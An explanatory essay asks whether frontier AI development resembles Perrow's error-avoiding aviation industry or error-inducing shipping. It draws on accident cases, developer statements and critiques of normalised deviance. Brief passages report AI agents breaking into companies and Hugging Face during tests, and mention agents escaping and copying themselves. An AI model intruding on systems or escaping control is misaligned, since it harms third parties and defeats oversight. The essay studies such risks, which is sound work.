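# Is frontier AI already an error-avoiding industry?

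## Error-inducing and error-avoiding systems

In the sociology of accidents, an *error-inducing system* is an industry whose structure and incentives make errors more likely and discourage people from learning from them. An *error-avoiding system* is one whose structure and incentives reward people for finding, reporting and removing errors. The terms come from the American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019), who used shipping as his main example of an error-inducing system and air transport as his main example of an error-avoiding one. Both industries move people and goods through dangerous surroundings on a schedule, and a single accident in either can kill hundreds of people. Perrow attributed the difference between them less to the machines than to how companies, crews, regulators, courts and customers deal with one another.

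Some people now apply the distinction to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that the few companies building the most capable systems already resemble airlines. Evaluating that argument requires some of Perrow's vocabulary and a fairly close look at what airlines have that shipping companies lack.

### Two variables and two kinds of accident

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984; second edition 1999), he sorted risky technologies by two variables. *Interactive complexity* is how far a system's parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. *Tight coupling* means that the system has little slack. Its processes run fast and in a fixed order, and operators cannot pause them, isolate a failed part or improvise a substitute.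 The two variables are independent. A dam is tightly coupled but "linear", Perrow's word for the opposite of complex, because an engineer can trace how one failure leads to the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled. As Perrow explained in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and retract a mistaken decision.

Where complexity and coupling are both high, people should expect *system accidents*, in which several small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. Perrow also called these *normal accidents*. He wrote that "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," and he called the accidents normal because they follow from the character of the system, however rare they are.

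Three Mile Island was Perrow's model case. Two pumps in the secondary cooling circuit stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have warned the operators. A relief valve then opened and stuck. Its light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut while a third of the coolant drained away over 140 minutes. All the initial failures occurred within thirteen seconds, according to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a text for a university course. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow judged that they could easily have handled any one of the failures on its own.

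A *component-failure accident* is one that investigators can trace to a preventable failure of a part, a person or a procedure. Such accidents are far more common than system accidents. Perrow counted among them the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the explosion at Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. In each case, he wrote, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes.

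Perrow's leading explanation for why people fail to prevent avoidable accidents in industries that can kill thousands was *production pressure*, the pressure to deliver sooner or more cheaply at the expense of checks. Better safety equipment does not necessarily relieve it. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Normal Accidents* gives one of Perrow's examples, in which truck drivers who trust their new brakes drive faster on mountain roads to save time and money, and the number of accidents does not change. Perrow also pointed to investigators who have a stake in the result. If they blame the operator, the company needs only a better-trained operator, whereas a finding against the design may force it to rebuild the plant. Finally, the public often bears the loss, which Perrow called the socialisation of risk. He described a large reinsurance company that earned more by moving premiums between currencies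 than by judging risks well. It employed fewer property inspectors and encouraged those who remained to sign up riskier buildings. More of the insured buildings burned, and the company covered the claims with its currency profits.

All of this concerns incentives and organisation, which can differ between industries with similar technology. Perrow's chart of complexity against coupling places marine transport and the airways (the network of routes, airports and controllers, not the aircraft) in the same quarter, as tightly coupled and fairly linear. If complexity and coupling alone determined safety, the two should have had comparable safety records, but they did not. Perrow explains the difference by distinguishing error-inducing systems from error-avoiding ones.

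### Shipping and air transport compared

Schedule pressure exists in both industries, but a ship's captain has fewer ways to resist it. In 1967 the captain of the tanker Torrey Canyon had to catch high water at a Welsh oil terminal or wait five days for the next suitable tide. He also needed four hours in calm water first, to pump oil between tanks and reduce the ship's draught by two inches. So he took a passage through the Scilly Islands that saved about six hours. Fishing boats delayed his turn while he was running at full speed, and when he ordered the wheel hard left, nothing happened because he had left the steering on automatic. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil along the coasts of the English Channel. Perrow admitted that nobody knows why the captain did everything he did, but argued that production pressure had contributed to the choice of route, and that this choice had removed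 the slack that might have absorbed the later mistakes.

Airlines face the pressure too. Perrow cites the writer William Langewiesche, who found that air traffic controllers judged themselves by how efficiently they used scarce landing slots and treated safe landings as a constraint. But an airline captain who refuses to fly has the backing of a union and extensive federal rules. One contributor to *Why Ships Keep Crashing*, a discussion on the mariners' forum gCaptain, said that ship captains would say no much more often under airline rules, and that shipping companies do not want this because it would reduce their profits.

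Aviation and shipping accidents also have different victims. That discussion reproduced Perrow's lists from 1984. When an airliner crashes, the victims and those responsible are easy to identify, and the courts are easily accessible. Passengers can also stop buying tickets, though a separate empirical literature examines how much travellers and investors actually punish an unsafe airline. At sea, the identifiable victims are mostly of low status and poorly organised. Oil and toxic cargo also harm people on shore, but those victims are anonymous and scattered, and the damage may be delayed.

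Insurance may make shipowners complacent, since insuring against a loss can cost less than preventing it. Regulation is also weaker than in aviation. Perrow concluded that ships could use much of the technology that made flying safer, including traffic control, but did not. The gCaptain contributors note that American rules require airlines to fit weather radar, while most small vessels don't have to carry any radar. *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting*, a National Academies chapter, concludes that the traditional arrangement of command and communication on a ship's bridge "induces rather than reduces" the potential for human error.

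The two kinds of system perhaps differ most sharply in their information on errors. Perrow had relied on official American reports of marine accidents until his student Leo Tasca compared four of them with the court records of the same collisions. In all four, the Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had neglected or ignored facts that would have made the shipowner liable, and the courts found for the claimants. These cases involved very large damages and are too few and unusual to show how often the bias occurred. Perrow suspected that weak unions, fragmented shippers and a weakened Coast Guard left nobody strong enough to object, and that the NTSB's aviation investigators faced more scrutiny. Marine reporting still had gaps at the end of January 2020, when the International Maritime Organization's database contained investigation reports for only 24 of 39 bulk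 carrier losses. The average report had taken 32 months to appear.

Airline passengers also include members of Congress and most people with money or influence, whereas elites, as Perrow's list has it, "do not sail on Liberian tankers". One objection in the gCaptain discussion is that the truly rich use private jets, but they share the airways with everyone else, so a failure of traffic control threatens them too.

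A better objection is that the comparison is between the worst of shipping and the best of aviation. Large American passenger airlines are among the safest operators in an industry that also includes ageing freight aircraft and poor countries' carriers. In 1996, by Perrow's own figures, 16 per cent of the world's air carriers had 70 per cent of the accidents, and Africa's accident rate was 26 times that of the United States. "Error-avoiding" is therefore best understood as a description of well-regulated passenger aviation rather than of everyone who operates aircraft.

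### Perrow's six conditions

Perrow later turned the comparison into a list of structural conditions, which he set out in a 1994 article, "The Limits of Safety", and in the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. Paraphrased and numbered, they are:

1. Experience with operating scale. The industry has grown slowly enough for people to learn how the equipment behaves at its present size. Nuclear power had not: at the time of Three Mile Island the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 with reactors that large.
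2. Experience with the critical phases. Crews often go through the most dangerous moments of the work. Airline pilots take off and land all the time, while the staff of a nuclear plant seldom shut it down and restart it.
3. Information on errors. People can find out what went wrong, and they share it within and between companies.
4. Closeness of elites. Influential people use the product or live near the hazard.
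5. Organisational control over members. The organisation can select, train and discipline the people who do the work. A navy can do this thoroughly, and a shipping line that takes on new crews from voyage to voyage much less so.
6. A dense environment of outside organisations. Regulators, unions, trade associations, suppliers, pressure groups and competitors have reasons to investigate accidents and enough power to press for changes.

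Perrow argued that a system missing any of these conditions becomes "error-neutral" or error-inducing. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) recommends a formal system of error feedback that rewards those who contribute to it (condition 3), but puts condition 6 above every other remedy. Perrow wanted outsiders to have a larger part in accident investigations and the changes that follow, to create "a dense network of independent organizations that keeps the risky system honest".

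The list's obvious weakness is that Perrow drew it from a handful of industries whose safety records he already knew, and he gave no thresholds for how much experience is enough or how close the elites must be. It offers useful questions to ask about an industry but cannot produce a score, and two careful people may well disagree about a young industry that meets some conditions and partly meets others.

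### How air transport came to meet them

Aviation did not start out this way. In the United States, federal *certification* (government approval of aircraft designs as airworthy and licensing of pilots) dates from the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Aviation companies had asked for the law because their leaders believed flying would never become a large business until the government enforced safety standards. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later Congress created the agency that is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with authority over both safety rules and air traffic control.

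Independent investigation took longer. Congress created the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and passed a law in 1974 to make it fully independent, reasoning that investigators cannot freely examine a regulator they are attached to. The board can recommend changes but cannot impose them. American law keeps its findings on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, which gives the parties less reason to fight over the wording.

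Confidential incident reporting came out of a failure to share a warning. In 1974 a TWA flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map and instructions from air traffic control. The NTSB found that United Airlines pilots already knew of the hazard, because United had an internal reporting programme and TWA did not. The FAA had tried a national scheme in the late 1960s, but pilots and controllers did not trust it, even though the FAA promised not to punish those who reported. After the Virginia crash, the FAA asked NASA to supervise a new scheme, and NASA hired an outside contractor to run it. The two agencies established the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. It offered immunity in all but extreme cases and published reports with the names removed. Perrow wrote that it received more than 4,000 reports a year and was struck by how readily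 pilots admitted fault. He wished that nuclear power and shipping had something similar.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The death rate fell nearly fortyfold. In 2017 no passenger jet in commercial service had a fatal crash, although Perrow had written in 2001 that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month.

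It is harder to establish how much of this is due to the institutions, because engineers also made flying simpler and more loosely coupled, in Perrow's sense. The jet engine is less complex than the piston engine, and separation rules and narrow air lanes gave controllers more room to recover from a mistake. The two explanations overlap, since investigators' findings prompted many of the technical changes, but we can't safely assume that another industry would get the same results by copying the institutions alone.

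### The Boeing 737 MAX

An industry can also lose some of the safety it has gained. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new fuel-efficient model from Airbus. The aircraft's larger engines changed its handling, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the new model without expensive simulator training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

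In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. An FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

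The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation in September 2020. It blamed production pressure, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, and Boeing's withholding of information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. The committee also criticised the delegation of certification work to Boeing employees. In Perrow's terms these were mainly component-failure accidents, although the confusion of alarms in the cockpit partly resembled a system accident. Conditions 3 and 6 had decayed. Information on errors did not reach the people who needed it, and the regulator had come to depend on the company. Condition 4 did not help, even though members of Congress flew on Boeing aircraft throughout.

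Other parts of the system did work. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and published their findings. China grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later and kept it grounded for 20 months. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it.

### What the label does not claim

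The term "error-avoiding" describes how people in an industry treat errors, not whether its technology is safe. Even with honest reporting, system accidents remain possible wherever a system is complex and tightly coupled. In one of Perrow's later examples, two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq, in clear weather, after three years of safe daily operations. Scott Snook, who studied the case, found no serious failure by anyone. Pilots, radar crews and helicopter units had each made small, practical departures from the written procedures, and that day the departures combined to cause the accident.

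The absence of a catastrophe does not show that an industry avoids errors. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential at American plants over 20 years. Perrow argued that a disaster requires the wrong wind, a crowd nearby and no warning, all at once, so an industry may go decades without one.

Some safety engineers think Perrow is too pessimistic about accidents in complex systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers can rule out whole classes of accident without predicting every scenario, and can limit the damage from the rest. A shipbuilder, for example, can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every cause of sinking. This is a fair correction to the idea that people are helpless against system accidents. It also makes the structure of an industry matter more, because someone has to pay for safety measures before an accident happens.

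### Frontier AI: companies and terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. The main US companies are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok). Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. A model is the trained program that produces the text, images or computer code. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a multi-step task with little supervision.

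*Pre-deployment testing* is safety testing done before a developer releases a model to users. Much of it is *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make the model fail or misbehave. Developers do this themselves and also hire outsiders. The AI Security Institute in Britain (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States (CAISI), both government bodies, also test frontier models. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

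Most frontier developers have a *safety framework*, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. They report a model's capabilities, tests and risks in a *system card*. A developer with doubts about a model may choose a *restricted release*, giving the model or some of its capabilities only to selected users. If problems appear after release, the developer can attempt a *rollback*, replacing the model or update with the previous version.

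## The case that frontier AI already avoids errors

On the optimistic view, the companies building frontier AI already have incentives that airlines took decades to acquire. They are few and conspicuous, their customers notice mistakes, and they can correct a mistake for everyone at once. None of the main defenders of this view uses Perrow's vocabulary, and most defend only part of the view, so the case as put here in his terms is a reconstruction. In its strongest form, it has five premises.

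### Five premises

1. A handful of firms build the most capable models, and each has much to lose. A firm that sells a model under its own name cannot easily pass the blame to somebody else, and a scandal over one model may cost it customers for all the others. Business customers add to the pressure. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that many of its early customers were companies that cared a lot about the model doing nothing unpredictable and not making up facts. Large, lasting firms can also select and train their staff, which meets Perrow's condition of organisational control over members.

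2. Huge numbers of people use the products every day, so faults show. Amodei remarked in late 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that a person can talk to a model 10,000 times and still not see some of its behaviours. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, whereas ten million conversations with the public would produce it about 1,000 times. Politicians, journalists and company directors use the same chatbots as everyone else. The premise therefore covers both information on errors and closeness of elites. It also covers some of Perrow's condition about critical phases, since models handle difficult requests all the time. The information is noisy, however. Amodei said that users constantly complained of models getting stupider when, for the most part, the companies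 had not changed them.

3. The developer hosts the model, so one fix reaches everyone. Users connect to it over the internet and get the corrected version without doing anything. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* has the same argument about self-driving cars: a human driver who passes a school bus may or may not learn from it, but one properly validated software update can change how thousands of vehicles behave. None of Perrow's six conditions quite covers this. It is closer to his idea of loose coupling, because the developer can pause the service or substitute an older model. The premise does not apply to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

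4. People outside the companies try to break the models. Besides hired red-teamers, academics and hobbyists look for failures and often publish what they find. Computer security offers a precedent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall internet worms that caused billions of dollars in damage. They credit the defence against such attacks to automated testing, better patching and *bug bounties*, which are payments to people who report security holes. Attackers could download the same tools for finding holes, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Red-teaming adds to the information on errors and to the number of outsiders looking for them.

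5. Governments test the models as well. Amodei said in the Fridman interview that Anthropic had agreements with the British and American institutes to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI describes partnerships with the same two bodies in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. Government testers have no product to sell, and they can compare competing models. This is the premise that comes closest to Perrow's favourite remedy, a dense environment of outside organisations.

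None of these gives more than a little evidence that frontier AI meets Perrow's first condition, experience with operating scale. Developers replace their most capable models so often that nobody has long experience with the current ones. The optimists' best answer is OpenAI's policy of releasing models in steps.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls this policy *iterative deployment*, and adopted it after changing its view of how AI would develop. It at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. At the time, it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive in one jump. In that case, developers could only rehearse for the jump and treat the systems they had with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In its view,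 the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Developers test a model, release it, watch how people use and misuse it, and correct what goes wrong. They build what they learn into the tests and safeguards for the next model. Because each step is fairly small, society also has time to adapt.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one example of this cycle. A small number of staff were using a model trained to work alone for long periods, and they saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and began to monitor whole sessions as well as single actions. It then restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed evaluation suite "can anticipate every behavior", so developers must combine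 tests with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

This is close to the error feedback that Perrow recommended, and it happened before wider release. But OpenAI itself found the failures, judged the fix and wrote the account, and Perrow distrusted investigators with a stake in the result.

OpenAI also stacks several defences, an idea it says it took from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. It trains the model to refuse some requests, monitors what happens after release, and protects its own computers, so that an accident happens only if every layer fails. If three layers each miss one dangerous event in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one event in a thousand gets past all three. But the failures may be related. At Three Mile Island, several safeguards failed in the same accident.

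OpenAI acknowledges that the policy has limits. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems", which is also Perrow's worry about operating scale. It also expects that a model's risks may one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case it might deploy the model only in constrained settings or to trusted users, or release the model's outputs but not the model. People can learn from mistakes in this way only while the mistakes are small enough to recover from, and OpenAI relies on its own safety framework to judge when they no longer are. The policy also suits a company that earns money by releasing models, though that doesn't make it wrong.

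### The race to the top

Amodei, who worked at OpenAI for about five years before co-founding Anthropic, described on the Lex Fridman Podcast how good practices spread between companies. In his account, one company gains an advantage by adopting a more responsible practice. Competitors then copy the practice, the advantage disappears, and the first company needs a new one. He called this a "race to the top" and said it did not matter who won, as long as everyone copied everyone else's good practices.

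One of his examples is constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge its own answers against written principles. OpenAI later published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The two are similar, though that does not prove one company copied the other. Safety frameworks are another example. Anthropic was the first to publish one, which it calls a responsible scaling policy, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company did so partly to encourage others to follow. Amodei told Fridman that people at other companies had reacted by pushing harder for something similar.

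Amodei (2026) gives the fullest account of the mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies whose offers they declined. Once a few have done so, other companies take much more interest in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it comes from many separate choices and people therefore underestimate it.

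In Perrow's terms, competitors, customers and journalists are part of the dense environment that pushes an industry to avoid errors. Scarce researchers who can refuse a job may exert some of the pressure that Perrow attributed to unions. But Amodei's claim is hard for outsiders to check, because he names neither the practices nor the companies that adopted them, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The mechanism should also work better for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can compare two companies' safety frameworks, but will struggle to learn which company isolates its models more carefully during tests. Amodei replied in 2024 that researchers are sophisticated and look at substance. That is plausible for people who already work in the field and have friends at other companies, but less so for customers.

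Amodei himself raises a further difficulty. A leading company can do more to push the others to improve, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

He has never claimed that competition is enough. The November essay calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". In February 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported him as saying that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". He was already asking for "surgical" regulation in 2024, and his requests have grown since. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that transparency laws no longer sufficed and proposed a regime modelled on the FAA. Qualified third parties would have to test powerful models for four things:

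- cyberattack capability,
- help with biological weapons,
- loss of human control, and
- automated research that could accelerate the other three.

The government could then block or reverse a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went on to say that companies must improve their models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. The sequel outlined legislation that would also limit how far AI systems may take over building their successors.

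So when Amodei compares AI with aircraft, he is mostly describing the regulation he wants. He would not need to ask the government for aviation's institutions if competition had already produced them in AI. Early American aviation companies also asked for federal safety rules. By that comparison, frontier AI would be at the beginning of aviation's development, several decades before aviation's safety record became exceptional.

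### Commercial and legal incentives

The case also has support from two people who do not run an AI company, the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper, they predicted that market forces would push organisations to keep people in control, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

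Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations that buy AI to screen new systems, giving them consequential work only after they have done well at less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and have it redesigned long before they trusted it with anything important.

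Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture and deploys cautiously, and it has the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results, and by the time of the essay it was about to close. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though the consequences are still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause the difference in commercial success. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only four companies and includes no statistical test.

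The example also depends on regulators more than it first appears. The California Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's authority to run a driverless taxi service in San Francisco after the company failed to report completely and on time, according to Scientific American. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role "small but helpful", yet they name the loss of Cruise's licence as a big reason it fell behind. In 2026, Amodei was still asking for regulators to have a comparable power over frontier models.

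They also don't think that markets normally produce safety on their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists races to the bottom in clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In each, companies could make others bear the cost of accidents, and customers could not easily judge how safe a product was. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear those costs.

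Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a vehicle crash, people can usually trace the harm to a product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still dispute what harm social media's recommendation systems have done, so no company clearly gets the blame. TikTok's success also pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This is perhaps the essay's most important distinction for frontier AI. There is an identifiable victim when an agent deletes a customer's database, but not when a chatbot makes many people slightly worse informed.

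They give three reasons why their optimism might fail:

- The competitive advantage from AI may be so large that companies race in spite of the usual checks.
- A company may be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy is little comfort, because "it might take down civilization with it".
- An inconspicuous user of AI may lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the last of these as speculative and mostly trust defences outside the model, such as email filters and secure computer systems. They also write mainly about organisations that use AI and worry less about arms races between model developers, so their work only indirectly supports the claim that those developers avoid errors.

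Their 2026 essay is more guarded about the coming years. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Restricting a dangerous model to selected users may help in the short run, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, so the delay is useful only if people use it to strengthen defences.

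### Jet engines and gradual improvement

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, makes the most direct comparison with aviation. In a TIME interview titled *Yann LeCun*, he dismissed the idea that someone will switch on a superintelligent machine, get a detail slightly wrong and lose control of the world. He said that would be like building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people in it without a test flight. Engineers do not work that way, and airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning. He told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. TechSpot quotes his conclusion that turbojets became "incredibly reliable and safe".

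LeCun is right that people who cannot design a reliable engine can still imagine hundreds of ways for one to fail, and that a list of imagined disasters does not show that a problem cannot be solved. This gives optimists a reason to think that today's faults are an ordinary stage of development.

However, TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind modern air safety, the history he appeals to. The lessons that the NTSB draws from each crash are also one reason for the improvement, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology, so engineers did not do all of the refining. Gradual improvement therefore needs somebody to investigate failures and make companies act on the findings. It also needs accidents to be small enough for the industry and its customers to survive.

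LeCun told TIME that making superintelligent AI safe was an engineering problem that "we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet had a good design for such a system. At a World Economic Forum debate, he called current generative AI useful but "not very controllable". He expects safety to come from a different kind of system, with built-in objectives that its outputs cannot violate. He does not say that AI has reached the airliner's stage, and his forecast about future systems gives little reason to call the makers of today's models error-avoiding.

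### What the case predicts

The full claim is therefore stronger than anything its best-known supporters have defended. It may still be true, and it has testable consequences.

If the risk to their reputation makes developers careful, those with poor safety records should lose customers, staff or investors. The loss must outweigh what they gained by hurrying. A fine or court order would be weaker evidence, because it would show the effect of the law rather than of the market.

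Central hosting and millions of users should mean that developers fix faults quickly and permanently. But speed alone is weak evidence of error avoidance, because a repair may create a new fault. Amodei told Fridman that training a model to drop one verbal habit can change a hundred other things. An error-avoiding developer would test for new faults after a repair and keep the old one out of the next model.

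Findings from red-teaming and government testing should lead companies to release some models with stronger safeguards, with fewer capabilities or to fewer people, and to withhold others. If the findings never changed a release, the tests would be little more than publicity.

Finally, if frontier AI already avoids errors, companies should delay launches when tests go badly, even if a competitor is about to launch. This is the most direct check on production pressure. Amodei writes in the November essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This fits the prediction, though it is one company's account of itself. Even an error-inducing industry will fix faults and publish test results when it gives up little by doing so, so the most informative cases are those in which a company had to give up sales or its lead over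 a competitor.

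## The case that it does not, and the view that it depends on the error

Critics agree with the optimists that a handful of companies build the most capable models and watch one another closely, but they expect this to make the companies hurry. Few of them use Perrow's terms either. The four-step argument below is reconstructed from several critics and tied to Perrow's three reasons why preventable accidents persist: production pressure, investigators with a stake in the result, and the socialisation of risk.

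### How competition could induce errors

The argument starts with how close the rivals are. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead to a six-week check. Anthropic also warned in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The warning shows that Anthropic feels this pressure, but it isn't evidence that the company gives in to it, since a prospectus lists every risk the lawyers can identify.

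Suppose that a developer normally tests a model for four weeks but cuts this to three because a rival is about to launch. Nothing goes wrong, so three weeks becomes the normal period, and before the next launch somebody proposes two. Each decision looks reasonable compared with the last, and nobody has decided to be reckless. Faster progress can also weaken testing, even if the test period never changes. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the same four weeks of testing would have to cover a larger jump in capability.

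When something goes wrong, the developer usually investigates itself. Much as Perrow's interested investigators blamed the operator, an AI developer can blame the set-up of one test, which is easier to fix than its method of training models, and so avoid reconsidering the shortened check. The developer may also control when outsiders learn of the failure. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

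Those three companies had no part in Google's launch schedule, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had no part in OpenAI's when OpenAI's agents broke into it that July. This is Perrow's socialisation of risk, in which the developer keeps the time it saves on checks while outsiders bear some of the added danger. But most victims so far have been identifiable organisations that can hire lawyers, which weakens the argument because they are more like airline passengers than the scattered victims of an oil spill. The argument is stronger for very large accidents, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

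### Normalisation of deviance

Sociologists call the gradual acceptance of shortened checks the *normalisation of deviance*. Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the Challenger accident. People repeatedly break a safety rule without disaster, until they no longer regard doing so as a breach. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies and contrasts it with the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers deliberately break a rule after weighing the costs and benefits. The people who approved Challenger's launch believed it was safe. If that is how disasters happen, a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards one.

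Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on past disasters: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

The Challenger disaster illustrates the first two. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol warned that the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. Earlier flights had returned safely with eroded seals, and managers took each return as evidence that the shuttle was safe. After repeated schedule delays, engineers who wanted to stop a launch also had to prove it was unsafe, whereas previously someone had to prove it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

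Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. This is a little too strong, since a safe flight is some evidence of safety, though often not much. Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been one in 25 on every flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened more than a third of the time. The inference is even weaker in AI, because each new model differs from the ones before it.

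*Structural secrecy* means that the division of labour and the chain of command keep information from the people who could act on it. At Three Mile Island, operators got used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting them, until practice differed greatly from the written procedures. The 737 MAX illustrates eroded oversight, because FAA managers delegated certification work to Boeing and also overruled their own engineers.

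Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms operating together in frontier AI:

- Production pressure comes from commercial rivalry and from the contest between the United States and China.
- When a model passes its tests and causes no incident, people take this as support for both the model and the tests, and the next model inherits the assurance.
- Safety teams and product teams work under different incentives, and several safety researchers have resigned in public, saying that their employers put products first.
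- Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a broader study of computing, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They list preconditions of disaster that they consider widespread in information technology, including relentless rush work, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". They add symbolic compliance, in which people carry out risk management as an end in itself. They also reject the idea of existential risk from AI, so their criticism does not depend on expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

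### How far the analogy goes

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because the full record of a drift towards disaster exists only after the disaster. Until then, they write, "consistency is not proof". Resignations and rewritten safety frameworks are consistent with a company that is drifting, but also with one that is learning under difficult conditions.

The choice of cases adds to the problem. All three ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end badly. Perrow had argued more generally in *Accidents, Normal* that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, while nobody examines the plants that had both and no accident. He also described a chemical plant in West Virginia that government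 inspectors declared very safe. When it released gas shortly afterwards, they came back and called it an accident waiting to happen.

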